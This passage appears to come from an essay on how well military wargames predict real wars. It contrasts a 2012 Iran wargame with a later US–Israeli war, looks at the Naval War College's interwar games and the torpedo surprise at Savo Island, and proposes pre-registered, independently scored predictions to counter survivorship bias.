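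Internal Look, a well-known Central Command wargame that *The New York Times* reported on in 2012, did worse on an important point. The game began with an Israeli strike on Iran, and the United States was drawn into the war after Iranian missiles hit an American warship and killed about 200 people. In 2026 the United States attacked alongside Israel from the start, and American deaths after nine months were about a ninth of that figure. The game was right that such a war could spread across the region. It may also have been right about the danger to warships, since an event that could easily have happened may not happen in a single war.

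Neither case shows what the classified war plans contained in February 2026. Planners may have predicted a long closure and been overruled, or they may have expected Iran's government to collapse first.

### The US Navy between the wars

The games at the US Naval War College before the Second World War are the usual example of games that prepared a force well. The historian Michael Vlahos counted 136 strategic games there between the wars, 127 of them against Japan. Early American plans called for the battle fleet to cross the Pacific quickly and relieve the Philippines. Repeated play helped show that the fleet would arrive worn down, far from any base that could repair it. By the mid-1930s the Navy was planning a slower advance that would capture island bases along the way, which is roughly how it fought the war.

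The college had advantages that a single game lacks. Its students played for about two decades, and many of them later commanded the ships. The Navy also held large annual exercises at sea, so officers could compare the games' assumptions with what real ships and aircraft could do. That comparison probably mattered as much as the number of games.

Admiral Nimitz's remark that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise overstates how much the college's games anticipated. Japanese crews had trained hard for night fighting, and American officers badly underestimated the range of their best torpedo. In August 1942 the Allies lost four heavy cruisers in a single night battle off Savo Island. If the rules give the enemy's torpedoes too short a range, players won't discover that danger, however freely both sides play. The college also devoted many of its tactical games to a war with the British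 navy that never happened, and few people mention those games now.

Forgetting the games that were wrong makes wargames look more accurate than they are. Suppose that ten pre-war games predict a long closure of a strait and ten predict that the navy will reopen it within a week. In either case, ten games will have been right, and journalists will write about one of them. That game's success is not evidence that wargames predict better than chance.

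A fairer record would require organisers to write down, after each game and before any war, what they expect a real war to confirm, how confident they are, and what would count as a miss. They would then give the list to someone with no stake in the result. For the strait, an entry might read, "If Blue destroys 90% of Red's known mines, there is a 70% chance that traffic will return to half its normal level within 60 days." An auditor could later score the entries from every game, leaving out the many about wars that never happen. Even a few dozen scored entries would be better evidence about wargames than the handful of games that became famous because their findings came true.
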